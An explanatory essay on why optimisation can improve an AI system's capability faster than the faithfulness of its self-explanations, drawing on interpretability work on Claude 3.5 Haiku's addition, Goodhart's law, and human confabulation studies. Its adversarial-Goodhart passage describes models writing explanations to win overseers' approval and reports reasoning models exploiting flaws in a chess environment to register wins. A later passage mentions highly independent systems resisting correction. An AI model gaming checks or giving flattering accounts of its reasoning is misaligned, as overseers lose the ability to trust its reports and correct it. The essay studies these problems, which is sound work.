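# Why optimisation can make a system more capable faster than it can explain itself

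## What does it mean for a system to do more than it can explain?

Optimisation is any process that repeatedly changes a system so that it scores higher on some objective. The usual example in computing is training a neural network. Optimisation improves a system's capability, meaning how well it performs the tasks on which people test it. Some of these systems can also give self-explanations, which are accounts in their own words of why they gave an output or took an action. For example, a language model, which is a program that produces text, will give reasons for its answers when a user asks for them. Capability and accurate self-explanation need not improve together, as an example from school arithmetic shows.

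### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly answers 36 + 59 without writing out any working. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces what happens inside the model between the question and the answer. The units of a neural network are hard to read directly because most of them respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a "replacement model" that imitates Haiku using about 30 million features, which are units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They then graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

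The graph for 36 + 59 contains parallel paths. One approximates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which in turn feeds a feature for sums near 92. Another path computes only the last digit. Features for the final 6 and the final 9 feed what the researchers call a lookup-table feature, which works like one entry in a memorised addition table, and this feeds a feature for sums that end in 5. Both paths are needed to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

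The graph describes the replacement model, so the team also intervened on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the path for approximate size stayed mostly intact and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The fit is not exact, since suppressing the final 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning would give 92. The lookup-table feature was also active in text that didn't ask for a sum. In one journal citation, it helped the model predict the year from the volume number, and when they swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the predicted year moved from 1995 to 1998.

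They then had the model answer the sum in one word and asked it, briefly, how it had got there. The model described the method children learn at school: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, add the tens to get 9. The researchers also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same set of features as for the bare sum, so a change of method does not explain the reply.

There is better evidence that the reply left something out than that it described something that never happened. Haiku has a path for approximate size, which the reply doesn't mention. It is harder to rule out that Haiku also does something like carrying. Lindsey and colleagues say they get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then see only a small fraction of the mechanism. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, notes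 that no one has yet found an addition circuit whose manipulation changes a digit and also updates the carry correctly, so the known circuits may not be the full mechanism. In Dalton's experiments on Olmo-3-7B, an open model, simple classifiers could identify the carry from the model's internal activity, but replacing that activity with activity from a matched problem never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that circuits for separate digit positions work largely independently, with carries probably handled elsewhere in the network.

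Like Haiku, some models have methods of their own. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other mid-sized models and concluded that they represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix, somewhat like adding hours by turning the hand of a clock.

### Learning to add and learning to describe addition

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Backpropagation calculates how each of the model's numerical weights contributed to the error, and gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This repeats over very large amounts of text. The later stages are called post-training. The Olmo-3 model that Dalton studied had three of these: supervised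 fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers; preference training, which makes the answers that a judge prefers more probable; and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and receives a reward when a check finds them correct. Reinforcement learning is outcome-based when the reward depends only on the final result, whatever reasoning led to it.

Suppose the training text contains "36+59=95". The adjustment to the weights depends only on how probable the model made "95", not on the method it used. Combining a rough estimate with a correct last digit works as well as carrying, the method taught in school. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from its own training runs that training a model to predict the next token can organise its internal activity into something that functions like a calculation, without any explicit algorithm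 to copy.

Suppose next that the text contains a pupil's account of how she added two numbers. The adjustment again depends on how probable the model made the next words, which are "carried the 1" because people describe addition that way. The model gets better at producing such descriptions, but nothing in training compares them with the features that led it to 95. Agreement with human accounts is at best a proxy (a measurable substitute) for a true account of how the model got its answer, and by Goodhart's law a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal under strong optimisation.

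Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests, but does not test, that this difference between the two kinds of learning may explain Haiku's false report. More direct evidence comes from classification tasks, where *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on the correct labels with models trained on explanations built to fit their own predictions. Training on the labels often improved the accuracy of self-explanations by less than 0.01, and sometimes lowered it. Training on explanations raised it by 0.094 to 0.292 for the larger models, depending on the style of explanation.

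### Terms for judging an explanation

Haiku's account of carrying is plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, but it is not faithful, because it doesn't report the factors that produced the behaviour. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers mostly measure plausibility by asking people for ratings or by comparing the model's explanation with a human-written one. The carrying account would do very well on the second test because it resembles what a person would write, which is also why it is suspect. Faithfulness doesn't depend on correctness either, since a model can reach a wrong answer and still accurately report what led to it.

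The carrying story is also legible, meaning a reader can follow and check it. For example, anyone can verify that 6 + 9 makes 15. The feature graph is closer to the truth but much harder to read.

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes as working before its final answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, it can be part of the computation, because the model's later words depend on the earlier ones. If Haiku had written the sum out column by column before answering, a report that it carried digits might have been true. But a chain of thought can also be unfaithful. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found internal features for the intermediate step in its written working, the square root of 64. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, the working described a calculation that they could find no sign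 of inside the model, though they acknowledge that their method may have missed it.

Introspection is narrower than truthful self-description, because an introspective report must depend causally on the internal state it describes and not only on outside evidence. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must influence the report inside the model, not through the model's reading of its own earlier output. Finally, the model must internally register a fact about its state before putting it into words, though the paper claims only indirect evidence for this condition. A model that describes itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) is right, but it may only be repeating a sentence from training. Similarly, if Haiku really had carried the 1, its reply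 would have been faithful, but it would not have been introspective if it only repeated what people say about sums.

Introspection can also be partial. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, planted artificial "thoughts" in open models and found that the models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify it.

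Self-understanding is how accurately a system can report the causes of its own behaviour. The term implies nothing about consciousness. Researchers can measure it by checking the system's explanations of its behaviour against evidence from inside the system, or by testing how much those explanations help an observer predict what the system will do on related inputs, a property called simulatability.

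### Whose understanding

People use "understanding" for at least three different things when they talk about trained systems. One is understanding on the part of the optimising process, and gradient descent has none. It calculates how the error changes with each weight and adjusts the weights accordingly. The calculation contains no description of a path for last digits, and it would run the same way if the system had developed a quite different method of adding.

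Or they may mean the developers' understanding. This is the subject of interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations by measuring and intervening on them from outside; the tracing of Haiku's addition is an example. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. They call the difference between what models do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap". Anthropic writes that its own models' strategies "arrive inscrutable to us".

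Here, the claim that capability outruns explanation concerns the trained system's understanding of itself. The gap is between what a system can do and what it can accurately explain about how it does it. This gap can stay the same while the interpretability gap narrows. When Anthropic's researchers traced the two paths, they learned more about how Haiku adds, but Haiku's own account of its adding did not change. The findings of outsiders still matter, because without them nobody could have known that Haiku's account was wrong.

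### Can lag, tends to lag, must lag

The claim has a weak, a medium and a strong version, which can be distinguished with some notation. Let *N* be the number of tasks that a system performs well after a given amount of optimisation, and *f* the share of those tasks for which its self-explanations are faithful. The gap is then *N*(1 − *f*), the number of tasks that the system performs well but doesn't explain faithfully. This is a simplification, because it assumes that tasks can be counted and that explanations are either faithful or not.

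The weakest form of the claim is that a system's self-understanding can lag behind its capability. One sound case is enough to establish this, and Haiku's addition is very probably one. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that every reported case is an error of measurement. For Haiku, better tools might show that the traced paths were side effects and that a carrying procedure produced the answer.

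A stronger claim is that self-understanding *tends* to lag as optimisation pressure grows, that is, as training or selection favours higher scores more strongly. One case proves little here, so the evidence has to come from comparing systems under increasing pressure. A gap that stayed level or shrank would count against the claim. Most measurements, however, are of something like *f*, the share of tasks a system explains faithfully, and *f* can rise while the gap widens. Suppose a system goes from performing 100 tasks to 1,000 while *f* goes from 50 to 80 per cent. The number of tasks it cannot explain has then grown from 50 to 200. Self-understanding has lagged in this system if "lag" means that the number of unexplained tasks grows, but not if it means that the explained share falls.

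*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling of model size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in the faithfulness of self-explanations. This is evidence against a falling share, but model size is not the same as optimisation pressure. The study also tested only whether edits that a model proposed to its input would flip its own prediction. A model could correctly say that changing 59 to 58 in a sum would change its answer to 94 and still be wrong about how it adds.

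The strongest claim is that, beyond some level of capability, no method of training or design can make a system's self-understanding keep up with what it can do. A single highly capable system whose self-explanations remained faithful across everything it does would refute this. No result so far demonstrates such a system, but some results remove one ground for the claim. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. But in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on tens of thousands of explanations derived from interpretability methods, and found that a model generally learned to describe its own internal features better than other models learned to describe them, even when the other models were more capable. The models often lacked this ability before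 the training. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, the trained copy was describing the original model and not itself. The training also covered only a few kinds of question.

The claim that a system "must" do more than it can explain has practical force only if it comes with a lower bound on how much the system must leave unexplained. There may always be something it can do but not explain, as a defender of "must" can reply, but one such task in a million would be enough to make the claim true.

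## Why would optimisation improve performance and leave self-explanation behind?

Self-explanation may lag behind performance because most training scores only what the system does. Optimisation keeps the changes that raise the score, whatever their effect on the accuracy of the system's self-explanations. Self-explanation therefore improves only when accurate self-explanation helps the system score higher, or when changes that raise the score happen to improve self-explanation too. Natural selection similarly acts on survival and reproduction, not on any explanation of them.

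Suppose gradient descent trains a network with weights *w* to raise its score *P*(*w*), and let *E*(*w*) be the accuracy of the network's self-explanations. Each training step changes the weights by η∇*P*, where ∇*P* points in the direction in which the score rises fastest and η is a small number. To a first approximation, this changes the accuracy of self-explanations by η∇*P*·∇*E*, where ∇*E* points in the direction in which that accuracy rises fastest. The change is positive if the two gradients are less than 90° apart, zero if they are at right angles, and negative if they are more than 90° apart. The training step never calculates ∇*E*, so nothing in it ensures that self-explanations become more accurate.

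The product could be positive or negative. A model that learns more vocabulary may get better both at answering questions and at describing how it answers them. But a model might learn to add by carrying, learn to describe that method, and later replace it with a quicker one, such as the parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its unchanged description would then be false. In the classification experiments of the previous section, training on correct labels often made almost no difference to self-explanations, as we would expect if the product were close to zero.

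### Keeping the most capable candidate

Selecting among finished systems can widen the gap between capability and self-explanation even while self-explanation improves. Suppose a developer trains *n* candidates and keeps the most capable. Each candidate has a capability score *C* and a self-explanation score *S*, both of which follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Suppose also, for illustration, that the two scores have a correlation of 0.5.

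Under these assumptions *S* = 0.5*C* + *e*, where *e* is the part of self-explanation unrelated to capability. The developer chooses by *C* alone, so the winner's *e* is 0 on average, and its expected self-explanation is half its expected capability. That expected capability is the average value of the largest of *n* draws from a normal distribution. There is no exact general formula, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, which is within 0.01 of the capability figures below.

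| Candidates | Winner's expected capability | Winner's expected self-explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 2.43 |

The winner of a million candidates explains itself much better than the winner of ten, but the difference between its capability and self-explanation scores is about three times as large. This difference compares the winner's standing among the candidates on each measure, because a standard deviation of capability is not the same quantity as a standard deviation of self-explanation. The winner of a million is the best at the tasks, but about one candidate in 130 has a self-explanation score above its 2.43. Whether the number of unexplained tasks has also grown depends on how the scores translate into tasks, which the model does not specify.

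*Why the tails come apart* explains the pattern geometrically. Plotting candidates' capability on the horizontal axis and self-explanation on the vertical gives a tilted ellipse of points if the two are correlated. The point farthest to the right is not the highest. Similarly, the baseball pitches that leave the hand fastest are not quite the ones that cross the plate fastest, although the two speeds are closely correlated. As the number of candidates grows, it becomes less likely that one will come first on both scores. But *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* stresses that the best candidate on one trait will still be well above average on a related one.

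Self-explanation falls in this model only under a further assumption. One possibility is a penalty that rises with capability, perhaps because the most capable systems use methods that ordinary language describes badly. If the penalty is 0.1*C*², then *S* = 0.5*C* − 0.1*C*² + *e*. Under the same selection rule, the winner's expected self-explanation rises from about 0.50 with ten candidates to 0.56 with a thousand, then falls to 0.06 with a million.

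If self-explanation also competed with task performance for the same limited weights, and nothing rewarded self-explanation, sufficiently strong optimisation would remove it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a similar trade-off in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, where a system divides limited resources among several attributes and only some of them count towards the proxy being optimised. They prove that if optimisation converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Otherwise the system could still raise its score by moving resources from an omitted attribute to a rewarded one.

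It is not clear that performance and self-explanation compete, since both draw on much of the same knowledge of language. A looser version of the claim has also been questioned. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often set the rest to extreme values. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* replies that this is likely when the system pushes the rewarded variables to unusual values, but not obviously true when those variables only need to take plausible values.

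### Neglect and Goodhart's law

The lag can look like an instance of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose, for example, that a central bank notices that spending rises and falls with the amount of money in bank accounts. If it restricts bank accounts to restrain spending, people may find other ways to pay, and the two quantities may stop moving together.

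Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The law therefore applies only when there is both a goal and a proxy for it. A developer who trains a model to add, and wants nothing else from it, has no proxy for self-explanation that could fail. If the model explains itself badly, it is because the developer didn't train it to explain itself.

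The law does apply if someone takes capability as a sign of understanding, as people often do with each other. A teacher who sees a page of correct sums assumes that the pupil could say how she did them. Capability is then a proxy for self-understanding, and training for capability can weaken the correlation between the two.

Even so, the basic numerical model is a mild case. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses "benign" for cases in which the proxy becomes less informative under strong selection but the goal keeps rising. In the model, the correlation between capability and self-explanation is 0.5 among all candidates but only about 0.15 among those more than three standard deviations above average in capability. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that such cases are not Goodhart's law at all, because the measure is no worse at the top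 than elsewhere. This is right about averages, because at every level an extra standard deviation of capability goes with, on average, an extra half a standard deviation of self-explanation. The post treats the falling correlation as a technicality, but it matters to a developer choosing among the most capable candidates, because capability is a poor guide to which of them explains itself best.

Neglect and Goodhart's law need different remedies. If nobody has trained a model to explain itself, training it to do so may bring large gains, as it did for the larger models in the classification experiments. But to reward explanations, a developer has to score them, and the score is a new proxy to which Goodhart's law can apply.

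### Rewarding explanations through a proxy

Developers can seldom observe all the factors that produced an output, so they are likely to reward a proxy that is easier to measure, such as readers' ratings. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy can fail, which often occur together. All four could affect explanations, but only experiments can show how often each does.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a rating is the sum of an explanation's faithfulness and the reader's error, the explanation with the highest rating was probably overrated, so it is less faithful than its rating suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant write that no inexact measure can avoid this, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems the easiest form to beat, using Bayesian statistics. These views are compatible because a developer who knows how large the errors tend to be can lower her estimate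 of the top-rated explanation's faithfulness, but she can't use that correction to identify the most faithful explanation.

In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation moves the system out of the range where the proxy tracked the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design limits. Suppose researchers find that readers' ratings of explanations track faithfulness in small models that use simple methods. They then use such ratings to train a much more capable model, whose methods have no familiar names. Readers may now prefer a tidy account in which the model adds by carrying digits to a true account in which it uses parallel paths. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because it involves a sharp change as the system is scaled up.

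A proxy can also correlate with a goal without influencing it, which leads to *causal* Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with answer length. Informative answers may tend to be longer and better, so a reward model (a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer) may learn to reward length. Selection then produces longer answers that are no better. Detail in explanations could work the same way. A system that reports its real steps may give more detail than one that guesses, but a system can also earn a reward for detail by inventing it.

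*Adversarial* Goodhart requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the person who set the measure. A model that benefits when its overseers approve of its reasoning might write explanations to win their approval. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its models too weak for such strategies and warned that its results might not extend to stronger ones. Later models have learned to exploit scoring systems, and Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, cite an example that involves a task rather than an explanation. In tests where reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had to beat a chess engine, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win.

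The damage a proxy does depends largely on how often it is wildly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy, and examines *G* among the cases with the highest *M*. If *G* and ξ are independent and both normal, the correlation between *M* and *G* among these cases falls to zero as the selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly.

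Another of their cases suits explanations better because the goal has an upper limit, as a faithfulness score between 0 and 1 would. They let the discrepancy follow an exponential distribution, in which large values are more common than in a normal distribution. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the goal rises at first and then levels off, while the measure keeps rising. Ratings of explanations would then keep rising after their faithfulness had stopped improving.

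The outcome is worse if the discrepancy between the measure and the goal follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are not especially rare. Selecting more strictly on the measure can then achieve less of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a measure with a correlation of 0.99 to the goal can safely be used to select the top 14 per cent, but no smaller share. Safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

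These results mostly assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption and give an example where large discrepancies tend to accompany small values of the goal. The expected value of the goal then falls in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where *m* is the level the measure must exceed and a larger *b* means a thinner tail for the discrepancy. With *b* = 3, doubling *m* cuts the expected value to a quarter. Explanations might behave like this if the most persuasive ones were mostly inventions. An invented explanation can be as neat as readers would like because it doesn't have to fit the facts.

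### When self-knowledge helps performance

The argument so far depends on the assumption that accurate self-explanation contributes little to performance. A critic can reply that planning, correcting errors and working with others require a system to know something about itself, so training on such tasks rewards self-knowledge. Maier and colleagues list situational awareness and long-horizon planning among the capabilities that optimisation plausibly produces, and write that leading laboratories are pursuing increasingly agentic systems, which act more independently. If the critic is right, the gap between capability and self-explanation comes mainly from training on short answers and should shrink as the tasks get longer.

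The objection is fully correct if performance depends on self-knowledge as much as on skill. Suppose that in the basic numerical model a candidate does a job only as well as the lower of its two scores, *C* and *S*, and the developer keeps whichever candidate does the job best. Both of the winner's scores then rise with *n*, and by symmetry the expected difference between them is zero. With a looser connection, the difference can still grow. If the developer selects on *C* alone and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the winner of a million candidates has a very high expected self-explanation score, about 4.4, but the expected difference grows from 0.15 with ten candidates to 0.49 with a million.

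A model can often do real tasks without knowing how it works internally. When it plans a calculation, it helps to know that it often gets long multiplications wrong and should use a calculator, but it doesn't need to know why the errors occur. Similarly, if a program it wrote crashes, it can find the faulty line by rereading the code and running tests, without knowing how its network produced that line. Knowing its internal methods would help only if the model could act on that knowledge, for instance by writing a sum out in columns when its usual method was likely to fail.

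Even when a network does use information about itself, that information may not affect its explanations. The network could detect that an estimate was unreliable and switch to another method, but have no internal connection between that signal and the text it produces when a user asks for an explanation.

Teamwork gives the objection more support because it requires reports in words. Suppose a system hands an unfinished project to a colleague, who relies on its account of what it did and why. If errors in the account make the project fail, training on the project's success will favour accurate accounts. But if the colleague can't tell a true account from a plausible false one, and the project succeeds either way, training won't favour the true one. Colleagues also mostly need to know what the system will do next, and it can predict that accurately without knowing the causes. A person can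 know that coffee in the evening will keep her awake without knowing what caffeine does to the brain.

The objection is therefore strongest for tasks in which the system must report why it acted, a false report lowers the score, and no written record or outside test could replace the report. Success on such tasks would preserve the self-explanations they require, but not necessarily an account of how the system adds numbers.

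### Limiting optimisation

If strong optimisation can damage whatever the objective leaves out, one response is to optimise less. Maier and colleagues argue for limiting optimisation in general-purpose AI. They first reject the common belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective, which they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. A finite network cannot represent the ideal solution exactly, finite data do not fully represent the world, and training stops before it finds the best weights. Even a model that satisfied its objective perfectly would satisfy only a proxy for what people want, because nobody can write down everything that people want.

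They then conclude from the theorems about tails that harm to the intended goal is a "plausible default" under continued optimisation. They call for a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can tell in advance at what point the harm will begin, and because they expect highly independent systems to resist correction once it does. Developers could stop training early to leave a safety margin, or restrict what the model can represent.

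Maier and colleagues' premises are stronger than their inference that optimisation is harmful by default. They write that avoiding the harmful case requires the discrepancy to have a thinner tail than the goal, but the theorems do not require this. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case of a bounded goal and an exponential discrepancy, the discrepancy has the thicker tail, yet the goal levels off rather than declining. Maier and colleagues also reason that a discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This makes a large discrepancy likely, but not necessarily a thick-tailed one, because the sum of many small independent errors tends towards a normal distribution, one of the mild cases. They are right that nobody knows the relevant tails for a general-purpose model, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that the worst case is the usual one.

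Maier and colleagues do not discuss self-explanation, and the effect of limiting optimisation would depend on whether self-explanation was still improving. In the basic numerical model, stopping at a thousand candidates instead of a million narrows the gap between capability and self-explanation from 2.43 to 1.62, but only by holding capability down, and the resulting system explains itself less well. In the version with a rising cost, the same limit keeps self-explanation at 0.56 instead of letting it fall to 0.06.

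Developers may be able to find out which version is closer to the truth, because self-explanation is easier to measure than the full range of what people want from a model. They could test it at intervals during training and look for a decline. But they would have to keep the tests out of the objective, since a test they train the model to pass becomes another proxy.

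## Has this happened outside machine learning?

Natural selection is the oldest example outside machine learning of optimisation making a system more capable without making it able to explain itself. Soon after it hatches, a cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest. Pushing them out gets the chick all the food, but it doesn't need to know that. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". He credits Charles Darwin with discovering that a process that understands nothing can produce a well-designed animal, and Alan Turing with the parallel discovery that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

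Dennett's claim is mainly that competence comes before comprehension, not that comprehension must always lag behind. He thinks comprehension comes in degrees and that animals and people build it out of simpler competences. His phrase "competence without comprehension" also leaves open how well a creature that can talk would explain itself, because a cuckoo can't give an explanation we could check.

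### An evolved circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an electronic circuit that Thompson produced by artificial selection and presented in 1996. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson provided none. The chip's components respond in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves repeat, and many people thought the task was impossible.

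The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which software can rewire. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. He started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The computer made the other 49 by recombining and mutating strings from the current generation, choosing high-scoring strings more often.

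The best of the first 50 circuits gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 2,800, the best circuit had switched which tone produced the high output. This did not affect the score, which measured only how much the outputs for the two tones differed. By about generation 4,100, Thompson could see no errors in the best circuit's output, and he ended the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

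To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held as many as he could at constant values without harming performance. Only 32 cells had to stay active, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these unconnected cells constant severely damaged performance, even though no other cell took its output as an input. Thompson suspected that such cells acted through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours.

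Later analysis explained some of this. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the path of certain signals, and they probably adjust the timing of those signals, because changing the delays in a simulation had a similar effect. The analysts also worked out how the circuit turns a brief internal oscillation into a steady output, but not how it measures time. Each wave holds the input high for either 50 or 500 microseconds. The circuit settles within about 20 nanoseconds of the start of this pulse, and the analysts could detect no further activity until the pulse ended. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end, the output correctly reflects how long the pulse lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips could do this. The analysts guessed that an unidentified capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

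Thompson contrasts this with how engineers work, which is to divide a system into parts they can understand separately and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise they couldn't work out the design. Selection on the output needs no such restrictions, so it can exploit physical effects that nobody has described. This supports the mechanism in the previous section, but the circuit is a poor test of self-explanation because, like the cuckoo, it can't describe anything. It is better evidence that outsiders' understanding can lag behind what optimisation produces.

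### People explaining their choices

People are a better test because they can say why they acted. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

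In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make students say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The pairs doubled the average frequency of the intended answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. These reasons may have been partly true, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that other causes may have mattered more than the ones they manipulated.

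People also reported influences that had no measurable effect. When a power saw ran outside a room where students were watching a film, 55 per cent of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched in quiet.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause the response, using theories they mostly share with others in their culture. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by asking women to read a job application and rate the applicant on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts in the application, including whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers then said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the application predicted how such facts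 would influence their own ratings.

| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers' reports resembled the observers' predictions, whether or not the reports were accurate. Both groups were right about intelligence, since nobody needs introspection to know that good credentials make a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess from a general description. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 would fail this test, because anyone who learned addition at school could have guessed the same.

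The experiment is less decisive than the table suggests. Each correlation is based on only five pairs of averages, one for each fact. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.14 from five points is compatible with a true value between about −0.85 and 0.91. Other psychologists reanalysed the data, objected to the original statistical tests, and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. They also complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report.

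*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that their own results may reflect demand characteristics, which are clues in an experiment about how subjects ought to respond. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that a shopper might suspect that position had influenced her and deny it to avoid looking foolish. The paper also rejects agreement between subjects and observers as evidence that subjects lack access. Two people can reach the same correct answer by different routes, but when readers and observers make the same mistakes, a shared theory is a more likely explanation than accurate introspection by the readers.

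Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong about the causes of their responses, so we can't use their studies to estimate how often people are wrong about this in ordinary life.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson mostly compared groups, so they could seldom show that a particular person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to do this. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, and then asked why the person had chosen it.

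The researchers excluded two people who saw through the trick because it was performed clumsily, which left 354 swaps to analyse. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of these at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting those they identified in an interview afterwards. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have noticed such a swap.

Some participants gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say they liked the woman's dark hair. Such a reason can't have caused the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen, so some trace of the true reason could survive the swap. Judges who didn't know which explanations were for swapped choices rated both kinds as equally emotional, detailed and confident.

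The card trick gave participants false information about what they had chosen, so it doesn't show that people's ordinary explanations are just as unreliable. Some participants may have forgotten the first face. The similarity of the explanations is more worrying, because it means a listener can't rely on confidence or detail to recognise an invented reason. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents this method, called choice blindness, as a way to resume the work that Nisbett and Wilson began.

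We know more about the source of the error in split-brain patients. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. In most people the left half controls speech, and after the surgery it receives visual information only from the right of where the person is looking. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleague Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw only to the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene only to the right half. The patient then picked out related pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

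The half of his brain that was speaking had not seen the snow, so it explained the shovel by what it had seen. Gazzaniga called the system that produces such explanations the "interpreter". Few people have had this operation, and in an intact brain the two halves exchange information constantly, so the case doesn't show how often healthy people make the same kind of error. But the patient, the shoppers and many of the people with swapped photographs all gave fluent explanations that probably came from a process other than the one that made the choice.

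### Reporting what is in attention

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that the accuracy of a report depends on what the experimenter asks for. In their model, people can reliably report information they are attending to and therefore hold in short-term memory. A person who thinks aloud while solving a problem mostly puts this information into words, and doing so need not change how she solves it. But if an experimenter asks her for information she never attended to, she has to infer it. Ericsson and Simon attribute the errors that Nisbett and Wilson found to such inference, since the causes of an action often never enter a person's attention.

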